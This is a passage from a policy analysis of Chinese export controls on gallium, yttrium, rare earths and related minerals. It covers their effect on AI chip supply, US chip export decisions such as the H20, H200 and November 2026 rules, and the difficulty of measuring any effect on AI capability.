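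Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said then that stocks would last months rather than years and that production of next-generation 5G chips was at risk. Such chips are mainly radio components, so a shortage would hurt phone makers well before AI developers. Startmag mentions shortages of tungsten, which is in the chips themselves, only in connection with defence.

### Signs that the protection is running out

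In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan could run out of yttrium within months. Xataka's *China está apretando el suministro de un metal que Japón necesita* says officials and executives expected shortages as early as the end of the year. Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* relays one Japanese official's warning of "a systemic risk to the world economy". The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied that yttrium was about to run out.

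Neither the Japanese officials' private alarm nor the government's public calm is conclusive. The officials had a reason to sound alarmed, because Japan was asking Washington to press China for more yttrium. Yuriy Humber, who runs a consultancy in Tokyo, told Reuters that the government wanted to avoid causing panic or handing China an early win, which would give it a reason to sound calm in public. Japan doesn't publish the size of its rare metal stocks, so outsiders can't check either account.

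The shortage would probably show up in chipmaking long before a factory closed. Coating companies would start refusing large customers as well as small ones. Chipmakers would wait longer for recoated chamber parts, and might use worn ones past their normal life and lose more chips to defects. Chipmakers rarely publish these losses, but toolmakers do tell investors when parts are late.

Chipmakers would also start testing other coatings. According to the mining magazine Skillings, a new coating may need lengthy tests for contamination, durability and performance. Companies would need to start these before their stocks were nearly gone, so a burst of testing could come well before any lost output. But they could also be testing as a precaution, so the burst would be weak evidence of a shortage unless deliveries were also late.

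Japan's yttrium imports are a more direct test. They averaged about 33 tonnes a month in the first nine months of 2026, down from roughly 109 tonnes a month a year earlier. If they stay that low through the spring of 2027 and factories keep running, Japan probably needs much less yttrium than it used to buy, or has far larger stocks than outsiders assumed. If Kioxia or another chipmaker instead misses its output targets despite high memory prices, and blames a shortage of coated parts, then the yttrium shortage will have begun to limit chip production.

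## How fast can buyers find other sources?

A factory that loses its Chinese supplier can draw on its stocks immediately and buy Chinese material through another country within weeks. Adding gallium recovery to an existing alumina plant takes a couple of years, and building a rare-earth supply chain that avoids China takes at least five. The quick responses are cheap, but most still depend on Chinese metal, and only the slow ones remove that dependence.

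### Stocks

According to Schnebele, American gallium users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, about two months of consumption. They had held almost exactly the same amount a year earlier, soon after China banned gallium sales to the United States. Judging by these year-end figures, they got through most of a year of the ban without running down their stocks.

The US government's defence stockpile contained no gallium when the ban began. CSIS proposed adding at least 50 tonnes over five years. At the prices Asia Times reported in September 2026, 50 tonnes would cost about $105 million outside China (roughly $2,100 a kilogram) and $12 million inside China ($247 a kilogram). CSIS also gives gallium a shelf life of one year, so the stockpile's managers would have to keep selling and replacing it. The limit is presumably on how long the metal's purity is guaranteed, since gallium doesn't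 decay.

### Gallium labelled as art supplies

The ban did not stop gallium from reaching the United States. Schnebele estimates that American imports of the metal more than doubled, from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to 25,000 in 2025, although the ban was in force until 9 November. Primary producers outside China made about 9,000 kilograms in total. Even if American buyers had bought all of it, at least 16,000 kilograms must have come from China, from recycled scrap or from older stocks abroad.

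Some of it certainly came from China. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described the method to Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025). Agents in China buy the gallium from producers, and a shipping company sends it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker was getting about 200 kilograms a month this way. At that rate, he would bring in an eighth of the gallium America consumes in a year. He wanted 500 kilograms a month, but larger shipments risked attracting attention. Gallium is dense, so 200 kilograms takes up about as much space as a cabin suitcase.

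Antimony, which the same ban covered, moves in much larger quantities and is easier to trace. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to a Texas company between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The shipping records don't prove where the metal originated, but the shipments are hard to explain unless it came from China.

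Germanium is the exception. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that American imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7,000 kilograms. Imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, probably because buyers were stocking up before possible tariffs on Canada, but combined imports of the metal and dioxide still fell by a quarter. In July 2025, Reuters had calculated that American imports of all three metals were on course to match or exceed their levels before the ban.

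Rerouting gallium was cheap in 2025. The average import price rose from $439 to $580 a kilogram, which added $3.5 million to the cost of 25,000 kilograms. The doubling of metal imports overstates how well buyers did, because imports of gallium arsenide wafers, which are 48% gallium by weight, fell by 42,000 kilograms. Total gallium imports across both forms fell by about 7%. Wafer imports had been falling since 2022, so the ban may not be the reason.

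American law lets companies buy these metals from anyone, so the legal risk falls mainly on the sellers. In May 2025 China began a campaign against false declarations, concealment and shipment through third countries, as Reuters reported in *China launches campaign to crack down on strategic minerals smuggling*. More than ten ministries and agencies are involved, including the Ministry of State Security, according to CSIS. In July the commerce ministry promised a joint enforcement centre, compliance guidelines and a blacklist of foreign violators, according to MLex's *China to set up enforcement center* (2025). Serious smuggling can bring more than five years in prison, and sellers can be prosecuted for failing to check who the final user is.

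Enforcement has continued since the truce. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) describes a large Chinese optics company whose chairman was under investigation in June 2026. Customs officers allege that the company exported germanium lenses as ordinary glass.

The campaign's effect is unclear. Large amounts of gallium still arrived in 2025, but by 2026 it cost more than eight times as much outside China as inside. Traders would have closed that gap if smuggling were easy. Rerouting also did little for Japan's yttrium users. 王 reports that they turned to South Korea and the United States but could not replace most of what China had withheld.

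### Scrap and substitutes

Recycling can start quickly where factories already collect their own waste. Cutting and polishing gallium arsenide wafers leaves a lot of scrap, and one plant in New York recovers high-purity gallium from it. Schnebele reports no gallium recovery from discarded products, which contain too little of the metal to be worth collecting.

Factory scrap stretches the supply of new metal but can't replace it. If a fraction r of what refiners process is scrap, each kilogram of new metal supports 1/(1 − r) kilograms of refined output. Japan's refiners use about 40% scrap, so each kilogram of new gallium supports about 1.67 kilograms of refined gallium. If the new metal runs out, factories make fewer wafers and produce less scrap, so the recycled supply shrinks too.

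Recycling works better for germanium, which recyclers recover from lens-machining and fibre-factory waste and from the infrared windows of retired military equipment. For the main energy minerals, the IEA expects average recycling rates to rise only from about 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040. Some scrap also leaves the countries that need it. The Council on Foreign Relations has warned that exported American e-waste may end up in Chinese-controlled supply chains, according to Gulf News' *How rare earths and 'critical minerals' have become a new geopolitical choke*.

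Engineers usually next try using less of the material in the same design, as magnet makers did in 2011. Replacing it altogether takes longer. Feras Alkhalil of Pragmatic Semiconductor, a British chipmaker, told Asia Times that changing an established process may take three to five years.

The replacement may also be a material that China controls. Schnebele lists indium phosphide as a substitute for gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, and silicon-germanium as a substitute in some transistors. Tolcin lists gallium arsenide as a substitute for germanium in some electronics. A company that spends four years switching between these materials may gain very little. Silicon avoids this problem where it performs well enough, as it does in many power supplies.

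### Gallium from existing alumina plants

The quickest way to add gallium supply is to fit recovery circuits to operating alumina refineries. The figures below come from CSIS, except for Wagerup's, which Asia Times reported.

| Plant | Planned gallium output per year | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 15 tonnes | Second half of 2026 |
| Metlen, Greece | 50 tonnes | By 2027 |
| Stade, Germany | 40 tonnes | By 2027 |
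| Rio Tinto, Quebec | Up to 40 tonnes | Not set |
| Alcoa's Wagerup refinery, Australia | 100 tonnes | Not set |

The three plants with dates would add 105 tonnes, two-thirds of China's 2022 net exports of 159 tonnes. All five would add 245 tonnes. AI needs much less, and the Greek and German plants alone would produce 90 tonnes, about the IEA's upper estimate of worldwide data-centre demand in 2030.

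Some of these plans will be late or fail. The owner of a zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, proposed a $150 million plant there to recover gallium and germanium, but put it on hold indefinitely in 2023. New producers also have to manage without the best Chinese resin. The IEA found only one or two specialised suppliers of equipment for refining gallium to ultra-high purity, so even if a plant produces raw gallium on time, purification may be delayed.

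### Yttrium takes longer

Yttrium is found mixed with other rare earths that react almost identically. Refiners dissolve the mixture in acid, then mix the solution with an organic liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. One pass barely separates neighbouring elements, so a plant repeats the step hundreds of times. The consultancy CRU, which 王 cites, estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which include yttrium.

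Most of the new supply is due in 2027 or 2028. Lynas, the Australian company that Japan backed after 2010, plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028. Its Japanese partner Sojitz expects additional medium and heavy rare earths from Malaysia in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Sojitz received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia in October 2025, 14 years after it invested in Lynas. Solvay, a chemical company with a separation plant in France, has agreed to buy mixed rare earths from Brazil, with shipments expected from 2028.

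USA Rare Earth has gone further, on a tiny scale. In November 2026 its demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide to customers, mainly for initial tests. The company has also begun commercial shipments from its Brazilian mine, but that product is a mixture, and someone still has to separate the yttrium from it.

Chipmakers may not need to wait for the big plants, because a few tonnes of oxide would coat a great many etching chambers. Their difficulty is getting toolmakers to approve powder from a new source.

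China's share of refining for all rare earths combined fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The agency projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. The market would still be highly concentrated, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of at least 4,900. This projection is a poor guide to yttrium, because China's current share there is 99%.

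The projects also include more mining capacity than refining or manufacturing capacity. The IEA expects mines outside China to have capacity for nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. Refineries outside China could handle less than 40,000 tonnes, and plants making metals, alloys and magnets about 18,000. Ore that these refineries couldn't handle would probably go to China.

### Why private investors wait

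The gallium price outside China seems high enough to encourage companies to build new plants. At $2,100 a kilogram, a plant making 100 tonnes a year would have annual revenue of $210 million. For comparison, the US government's equity stake in the Wagerup project is $174 million.

But the plant would sell its gallium years from now, at a price nobody knows. Its own output would push the price down, since 100 tonnes is a lot in a market this small. China could push it down much further by approving more exports or restarting its idle plants. At the Chinese price of $247 a kilogram, revenue would fall to about $25 million. If the plant cost $300 a kilogram to run, the owners would have to shut it or cover its losses. China might not need to flood the market to keep the plant from being built, because banks won't lend if they think China could do so.

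A price floor moves this risk to the government. Suppose the floor is $600 a kilogram and the market price falls to $247. The government would pay the $353 difference, or $35.3 million a year on 100 tonnes. If the plant prevented the whole $3.1 billion loss that the US Geological Survey estimated for a year without Chinese gallium, the subsidy would be worth paying once the chance of such a cutoff exceeded 1.1% a year. The plant would prevent only part of the loss, so the true threshold is higher, but not drastically. A floor also gives Chinese producers less reason to undercut the plant, since they would lose revenue without forcing it to close.

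Price floors are expensive compared with paying part of the construction cost. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the IEA calculates that price support raises the yearly return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government about $18 million a year. A cash grant raises it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million, so it adds nearly three times as much return per dollar. This comparison slightly understates the value of floors, because a grant doesn't help an owner whose price has collapsed.

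Purchase guarantees address a different risk, that customers will return to the cheaper Chinese product. A government can provide such a guarantee by promising to buy from new plants for its stockpile. But if it fills the stockpile during a shortage, it bids against the factories the stockpile is meant to protect.

### What governments have done

The American deal with MP Materials combines most of these tools. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for ten years. The market price was then around $60. The department also promised that all the magnets from a planned factory would have buyers for ten years. Apple separately committed to buy $500 million of MP's magnets, according to TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply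 Chain Risk* (2026).

The MP deal came too late to explain much of the fall in China's refining share since 2023, but it seems to have become a model. USA Rare Earth has a 15-year contract with a government-backed buyer that sets minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. Yttrium, the rare earth in shortest supply, has no minimum price. 王 attributes this to the steady long-term demand for magnet metals, whereas yttrium is expensive only because China is withholding it.

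In February 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals for civilian manufacturers, funded by a $10 billion government loan and nearly $2 billion of private money. That is far more than the markets for gallium or yttrium are worth. Yet the price of yttrium outside China roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and May 2026, so the stockpile hasn't relieved the yttrium shortage.

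The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since 2024, sets goals for 2030. The EU should process 40% of the strategic materials it uses and get no more than 65% of any of them from one outside country. Companies don't have to meet these goals. More practically, the act gives selected projects, including Metlen's gallium plant, quicker permits and easier access to finance.

The G7 countries agreed on a minerals action plan and a production alliance in June 2025. Canada followed in October with 26 investments and other measures, meant to unlock $6.4 billion of projects. But the United States imposed 50% tariffs on Canadian goods in summer 2026, and Ontario's premier threatened to stop mineral exports in response. Canada is a leading source of US gallium imports and supplied 37% of US germanium dioxide imports between 2021 and 2024, so the dispute could undo some of the alliance's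 gains.

Efforts to find other sources have achieved little so far. Public finance commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, but total investment in the sector fell by 9% in 2025. The United States relied entirely on imports for 16 minerals that year, one more than in 2024, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. Most of the money is too recent for anything to have been built with it.

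### How long the leverage lasts

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of when a Chinese cutoff would stop being a serious threat to AI hardware. It allows for projects running a year or two late and assumes that AI companies can outbid other users.

| Material | Relief within a year | Larger new supply | Leverage over AI hardware fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Recycling; Belgian and Canadian supply | Recovery at zinc smelters | Already weak |
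| Gallium | Rerouting; factory scrap | Greece and Germany, 2027 | 2027–2029 |
| Indium phosphide | Japanese wafers, if any are free | Substrate plants now expanding | 2028–2029 |
| Yttrium | Stocks; finished coating powder | Malaysia and France, 2028 | 2028–2030 |
| Magnet rare earths | Weaker magnets; flash storage | Gradual growth to 2035 | Early 2030s |

Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would remain exposed for longer, because they need more material and, for some uses, have no substitute.

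Export restrictions shorten these periods by raising prices, which makes competing plants more profitable. At the early 2025 price of $6 a kilogram, a plant making 100 tonnes of yttrium oxide a year would have had annual revenue of $600,000, too little for anyone to build it. At $1,150 a kilogram, its revenue would be $115 million. Governments also respond to the restrictions by funding plants that the market price would never justify.

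China can slow the development of other sources by relaxing its controls before the new plants open, as it did with the rare-earth quotas in 2015, the year Molycorp went bankrupt. Cheap Chinese yttrium in 2027 would make business harder for companies now planning to sell it in 2028. This tactic should work less well against producers with guaranteed prices, such as MP, whose price floor runs until about 2035 however cheaply China sells.

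## Have mineral controls changed the rules on AI chips?

A supplier may be able to win a concession through fear of a shortage, even if no factory runs short. China's rare-earth controls have changed American technology rules in this way since 2025. They led Washington to suspend a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and they probably helped Nvidia win permission to sell its H20 chip in China. There is little evidence that they led to sales of the much stronger H200, and China itself has kept most of those chips out.

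### When threats succeed

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany gained influence over south-eastern Europe by becoming the region's main customer. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he argued that a country gains power over a trading partner when the partner would find the trade hard to replace. Businesses in the partner country that depend on the trade then press their government to stay on good terms with the other country.

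The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Much of the world's finance and data passes through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off or monitor what passes through. China can do both through its export licensing, but the United States also controls hubs, including advanced chips and the software for designing them, so each government can threaten the other.

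The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have built formal models of economic coercion, in which a target gives in if complying costs it less than losing the trade. Adding some uncertainty to that condition gives

(p − q) × L > K

Here L is the target's loss from a cutoff and K is its loss from making the concession. The chance of a cutoff is p if the target refuses and q if it gives in. A threat can fail because the target doesn't believe it or because the target expects to lose its supply whatever it does.

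Rare earths give China far more leverage in bargaining over AI chips than gallium does, even though AI hardware barely uses them. In the IMF working paper's rare-earth scenario, the US loses 1.5% of GDP, or more than $400 billion a year, while a year without Chinese gallium would cost it $3.1 billion. A concession that lowered the chance of the rare-earth loss by ten percentage points would be worth over $40 billion to the US.

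### Magnets, software and the H20

Nvidia weakened its H20 accelerator to comply with earlier American limits. In April 2025, the month China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and said the requirement would last indefinitely, but it reversed course three months later.

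The United States and China agreed a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva on 11 May. China then delayed rare-earth licences while American manufacturers began shutting down operations for lack of material, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Washington had imposed countermeasures because China was "slow-rolling" magnets, CNN reported. In the same period, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It had lifted those restrictions by 3 July, after further talks in London, apparently as part of the deal, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*.

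It is fairly clear that the United States lifted its software restrictions in exchange for Chinese export approvals. In early July, China's commerce ministry also said that the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, while China was approving export applications. But the exchange only removed a restriction that was a few weeks old.

US officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the H20 controls were a bargaining tool in talks with China over rare earths. On 11 June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told senators there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*, 2025). He cited the H20 controls as proof that the administration was getting tougher. On 15 July he called the same controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva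 and London (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). That day Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

China denied this, and its commerce ministry said on 18 July that Washington had approved H20 exports on its own initiative, according to a translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025).

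All three statements suited the people making them. In June, admitting to a trade of chips for minerals would have looked weak. In July, when members of Congress from both parties were attacking the sale, magnets were easier to defend as a reason than a favour to Nvidia. Beijing did not want to look as if it had made concessions to get a deliberately weakened chip. On 23 July, Lutnick said that the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser magnet restrictions (Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025)). An American offer that China never formally accepted would fit both governments' accounts.

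### The rule on subsidiaries

The strongest case is the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, to listed companies' subsidiaries. China called the rule "extremely egregious", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Ten days later, China announced its sweeping rare-earth rules.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule among the American concessions at Busan, and China's suspension of its October rules among the Chinese ones. The governments never published a joint text, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* says their separate summaries largely agree. Both suspensions now run to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension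 Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the American suspension as an exchange for the rare-earth suspension.

Washington probably would not have dropped a rule it had just issued if China had not threatened something worse. But China also gave up its new rules, so the exchange mostly returned both sides to where they had stood in September. The White House claimed that China's general licences meant the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023, but the licensing system stayed in place.

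China's leverage may also have kept Washington from issuing new rules. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had orders to avoid tough moves on China during the trade talks, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). China-related additions to the Entity List fell from a record 257 in 2024 to 131 in 2025. In The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, the consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu interpreted the US retreat as an acknowledgement of China's growing leverage.

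Any freeze was incomplete. A month after the FT report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped letting a few foreign chipmakers ship equipment to their Chinese factories without licences, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The Affiliates Rule followed a month later.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and outperforms any chip Chinese companies can make. Unlike the H20 reversal, the decision gave China access to a chip that earlier rules had barred.

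The documentary evidence for a link to minerals is weakest here. The White House's list of Busan concessions includes no AI chip sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It said the sales would strengthen American technology and did not mention minerals. Exporters must show that the sales won't reduce chip supply for American customers, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the maker ships to users in the United States.

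The decision came less than six weeks after Busan, and a truce may have made such a sale easier to approve. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, because many other events happened in those weeks.

### Lobbying, money and dependence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump days before the H20 reversal and lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote after the H20 decision that Nvidia had gone from the main target of US technology controls to the main influence on them. But Nvidia also sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China and didn't get it, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

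Revenue probably mattered less. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the renewed sales to China. Bessent suggested extending the model to other industries, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025). Nvidia had estimated that the H20 curbs would cost it $15 billion in sales, and 15% of that is $2.25 billion. This is a small sum for the US government and tiny compared with the possible cost of a rare-earth cutoff, so the revenue share looks more like a condition added to a decision already made than a reason for it.

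The administration also argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Bessent defended H20 sales by saying that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, already had an equivalent. That argument fails for the H200, because China had nothing as good. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials came to believe H200 sales could slow China's push for technological independence while the United States withheld its newest chips. This is the best-supported explanation for the H200 sales, and it would make sense even if China had no rare earths.

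These motives can reinforce one another. A president who already finds Nvidia's case attractive needs little extra pressure from the magnet shortage to be persuaded. For the H20, minerals probably affected the timing and made the decision easier to defend. For the H200, they may only have improved the mood.

### Indium phosphide at the summit

By May 2026 the United States was asking China for help with indium phosphide, an AI input. American and Chinese negotiators discussed licences for it in Seoul before Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May, according to Chen and Mo. Coherent's chief executive travelled to Beijing in Trump's business delegation, partly because of the licensing delays. At least two large American makers of photonic chips had asked industry groups to help them get licences. These companies behaved much like Hirschman's traders, because their supplies depended on good relations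 with Beijing.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Chen and Mo that China was learning to slow exports of upstream materials or attach conditions to them, without blocking finished optical products. AXT received new permits later in May, so the American request seems to have had some effect. It is unclear what China got in return. Reuters reported the same month that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but nobody has shown that this was in exchange for the permits.

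### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

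The rule still lets Chinese companies rent computing power inside the United States, and it exempts systems that recommend products and videos. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre can become subject to the rule after its chips arrive if it starts serving a Chinese customer.

China's commerce ministry objected that the rule broke the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while minerals flowed. Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole, which would leave that bargain intact. Without a published text,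 outsiders can't tell which side is right.

If the bargain existed, the rule shows that it gave China little protection. This may be partly because the United States felt it wasn't getting its side of the deal. Earlier in November, Bessent and the US trade representative had complained to China's vice-premier that magnets were arriving too slowly. In the formula, slow deliveries raise q, the chance of a shortage even after a concession, which makes conceding less worthwhile. Delays had helped bring the United States into negotiations in 2025, but they may have weakened China's bargaining position a year later.

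K, what Washington would lose by making the concession, had probably risen as well. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July, had alarmed American policymakers by narrowing the gap with the leading American systems. The more strongly Washington believes that compute decides who leads in AI, the more minerals China has to offer or withhold to get access to compute.

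Trump may also have thought the threat was fading. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* quotes him saying the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months. That is very unlikely for heavy rare earths, given how long separation plants take to build. And if Trump believed it, he would have been safer waiting ten months to issue the rule.

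Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule came out, while Congress was criticising the Commerce Department over suspected chip smuggling through Singapore. China's mineral leverage hadn't changed that week, which suggests that Nvidia's influence explains some of what analysts had credited to rare earths. This is only one case, though, and lawyers described the rule as long-awaited, so officials had probably drafted much of it before Huang left.

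China has not retaliated with minerals so far. It could have restored its ban on mineral exports to the United States by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension within a week of the summit. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the extension was "only for two months". The new American rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February, to get licences. Both of China's suspensions end in January, so China can reimpose its October rules and its ban before the American rule takes full effect.

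### How much compute did China gain?

The US permits allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters. The limit may be as high as 100,000 each, the figure James (2026) gives in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Far fewer arrived. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, covering the H200 and related chips, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments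 to China* (2026) reports. At the price of about $27,000 in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, that would buy 89,000 H200s:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without saying why.

Beijing was the main obstacle. It had already told companies to stop buying the H20, which left about 700,000 of those chips idle in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November 2026 Reuters report, says about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong and that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia hasn't counted most of them as sold, or the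 figure is too high.

The table converts these quantities into B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each H200 counts as about 40% of a B300, which is roughly the ratio of their performance on 8-bit calculations. The last column compares the converted quantities with Huawei's expected 2026 output of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, an Institute for Progress estimate cited by the Hudson Institute.

| Quantity | H200s | B300-equivalents | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output |
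|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, August–October 2026 | up to 89,000 | 36,000 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Reported ceiling on Chinese approvals | 200,000 | 80,000 | 0.5–1.3 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 240,000 | 1.5–3.9 |
| US permits for ten companies | 750,000 | 300,000 | 1.9–4.8 |

Even the smallest quantity is a useful addition to China's domestic supply, although it is only about 0.5% of American production in 2026, which the same estimate puts at 6.9 million B300-equivalents. The permits could have mattered much more. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, calculated that exporting the maximum the rule allows would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level.

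China may lose more from the November rule than it has gained from the H200. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the rule eliminated half of the rented capacity at the end of 2026, China would lose an eighth of its AI compute. The actual loss will depend largely on enforcement and on how many licences Washington grants.

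Beijing's refusal to let the chips in complicates the case for mineral leverage. If China had wanted H200s above all, it would hardly have left them in Hong Kong. It may have wanted other concessions, such as access to chipmaking equipment, or the option to buy H200s without buying them regularly and becoming dependent on them. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, since the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

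Mineral controls may have increased the number of AI chips in the world. Withholding minerals to deny a rival hardware should reduce that number, but a deal that reopens chip sales increases it. When Chinese orders for the H200 passed two million in December 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and asked its manufacturer, TSMC, to make more. If Nvidia met the American condition that sales to China must not reduce supply to US customers, the chips it made for China added to the world total. How much of that increase resulted from rare earth controls depends on how much they influenced the decision to allow H200 sales, and the evidence suggests they influenced it only slightly.

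## Does restricting hardware inputs slow AI capabilities?

No known study isolates the effect of a mineral control on AI capability, meaning what models can do. Akimitsu treats capability as something companies produce from a stack of inputs, with minerals far upstream, but sets out to measure how concentrated each layer is, not how mineral controls affect capability. The available evidence is indirect and covers how fast compute grew under the mineral controls, how closely capability follows compute, and what happened to Chinese AI when the United States withheld chips.

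### What a direct study would need

To measure whether mineral controls slow AI, a researcher would have to estimate how much compute developers would have installed without them. China's licensing of indium phosphide offers a possible comparison, because permits came in irregular batches and some laser makers depended on AXT's Chinese plants while others bought from Japan. The researcher could trace both groups' lasers to data centres and check whether clusters using lasers from the AXT-dependent group opened later. But some of AXT's customers turned to Japanese suppliers when permits stalled, so the shortage probably also affected the laser makers that already bought from Japan.

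Capability is also hard to measure precisely enough to detect a short delay. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The top score rose from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 0.9 points a month. Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 159.4, which spans about nine months of progress at that rate. A two-week delay, about the most that the indium phosphide controls are likely to have caused, would lower the top score by 0.4 points.

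Averaging over many models would narrow that range, but companies also time their releases to suit their business, so a two-week difference would still be very hard to detect. A study would be more likely to succeed if it measured when clusters opened and estimated the effect on capability from those dates.

### Compute kept growing

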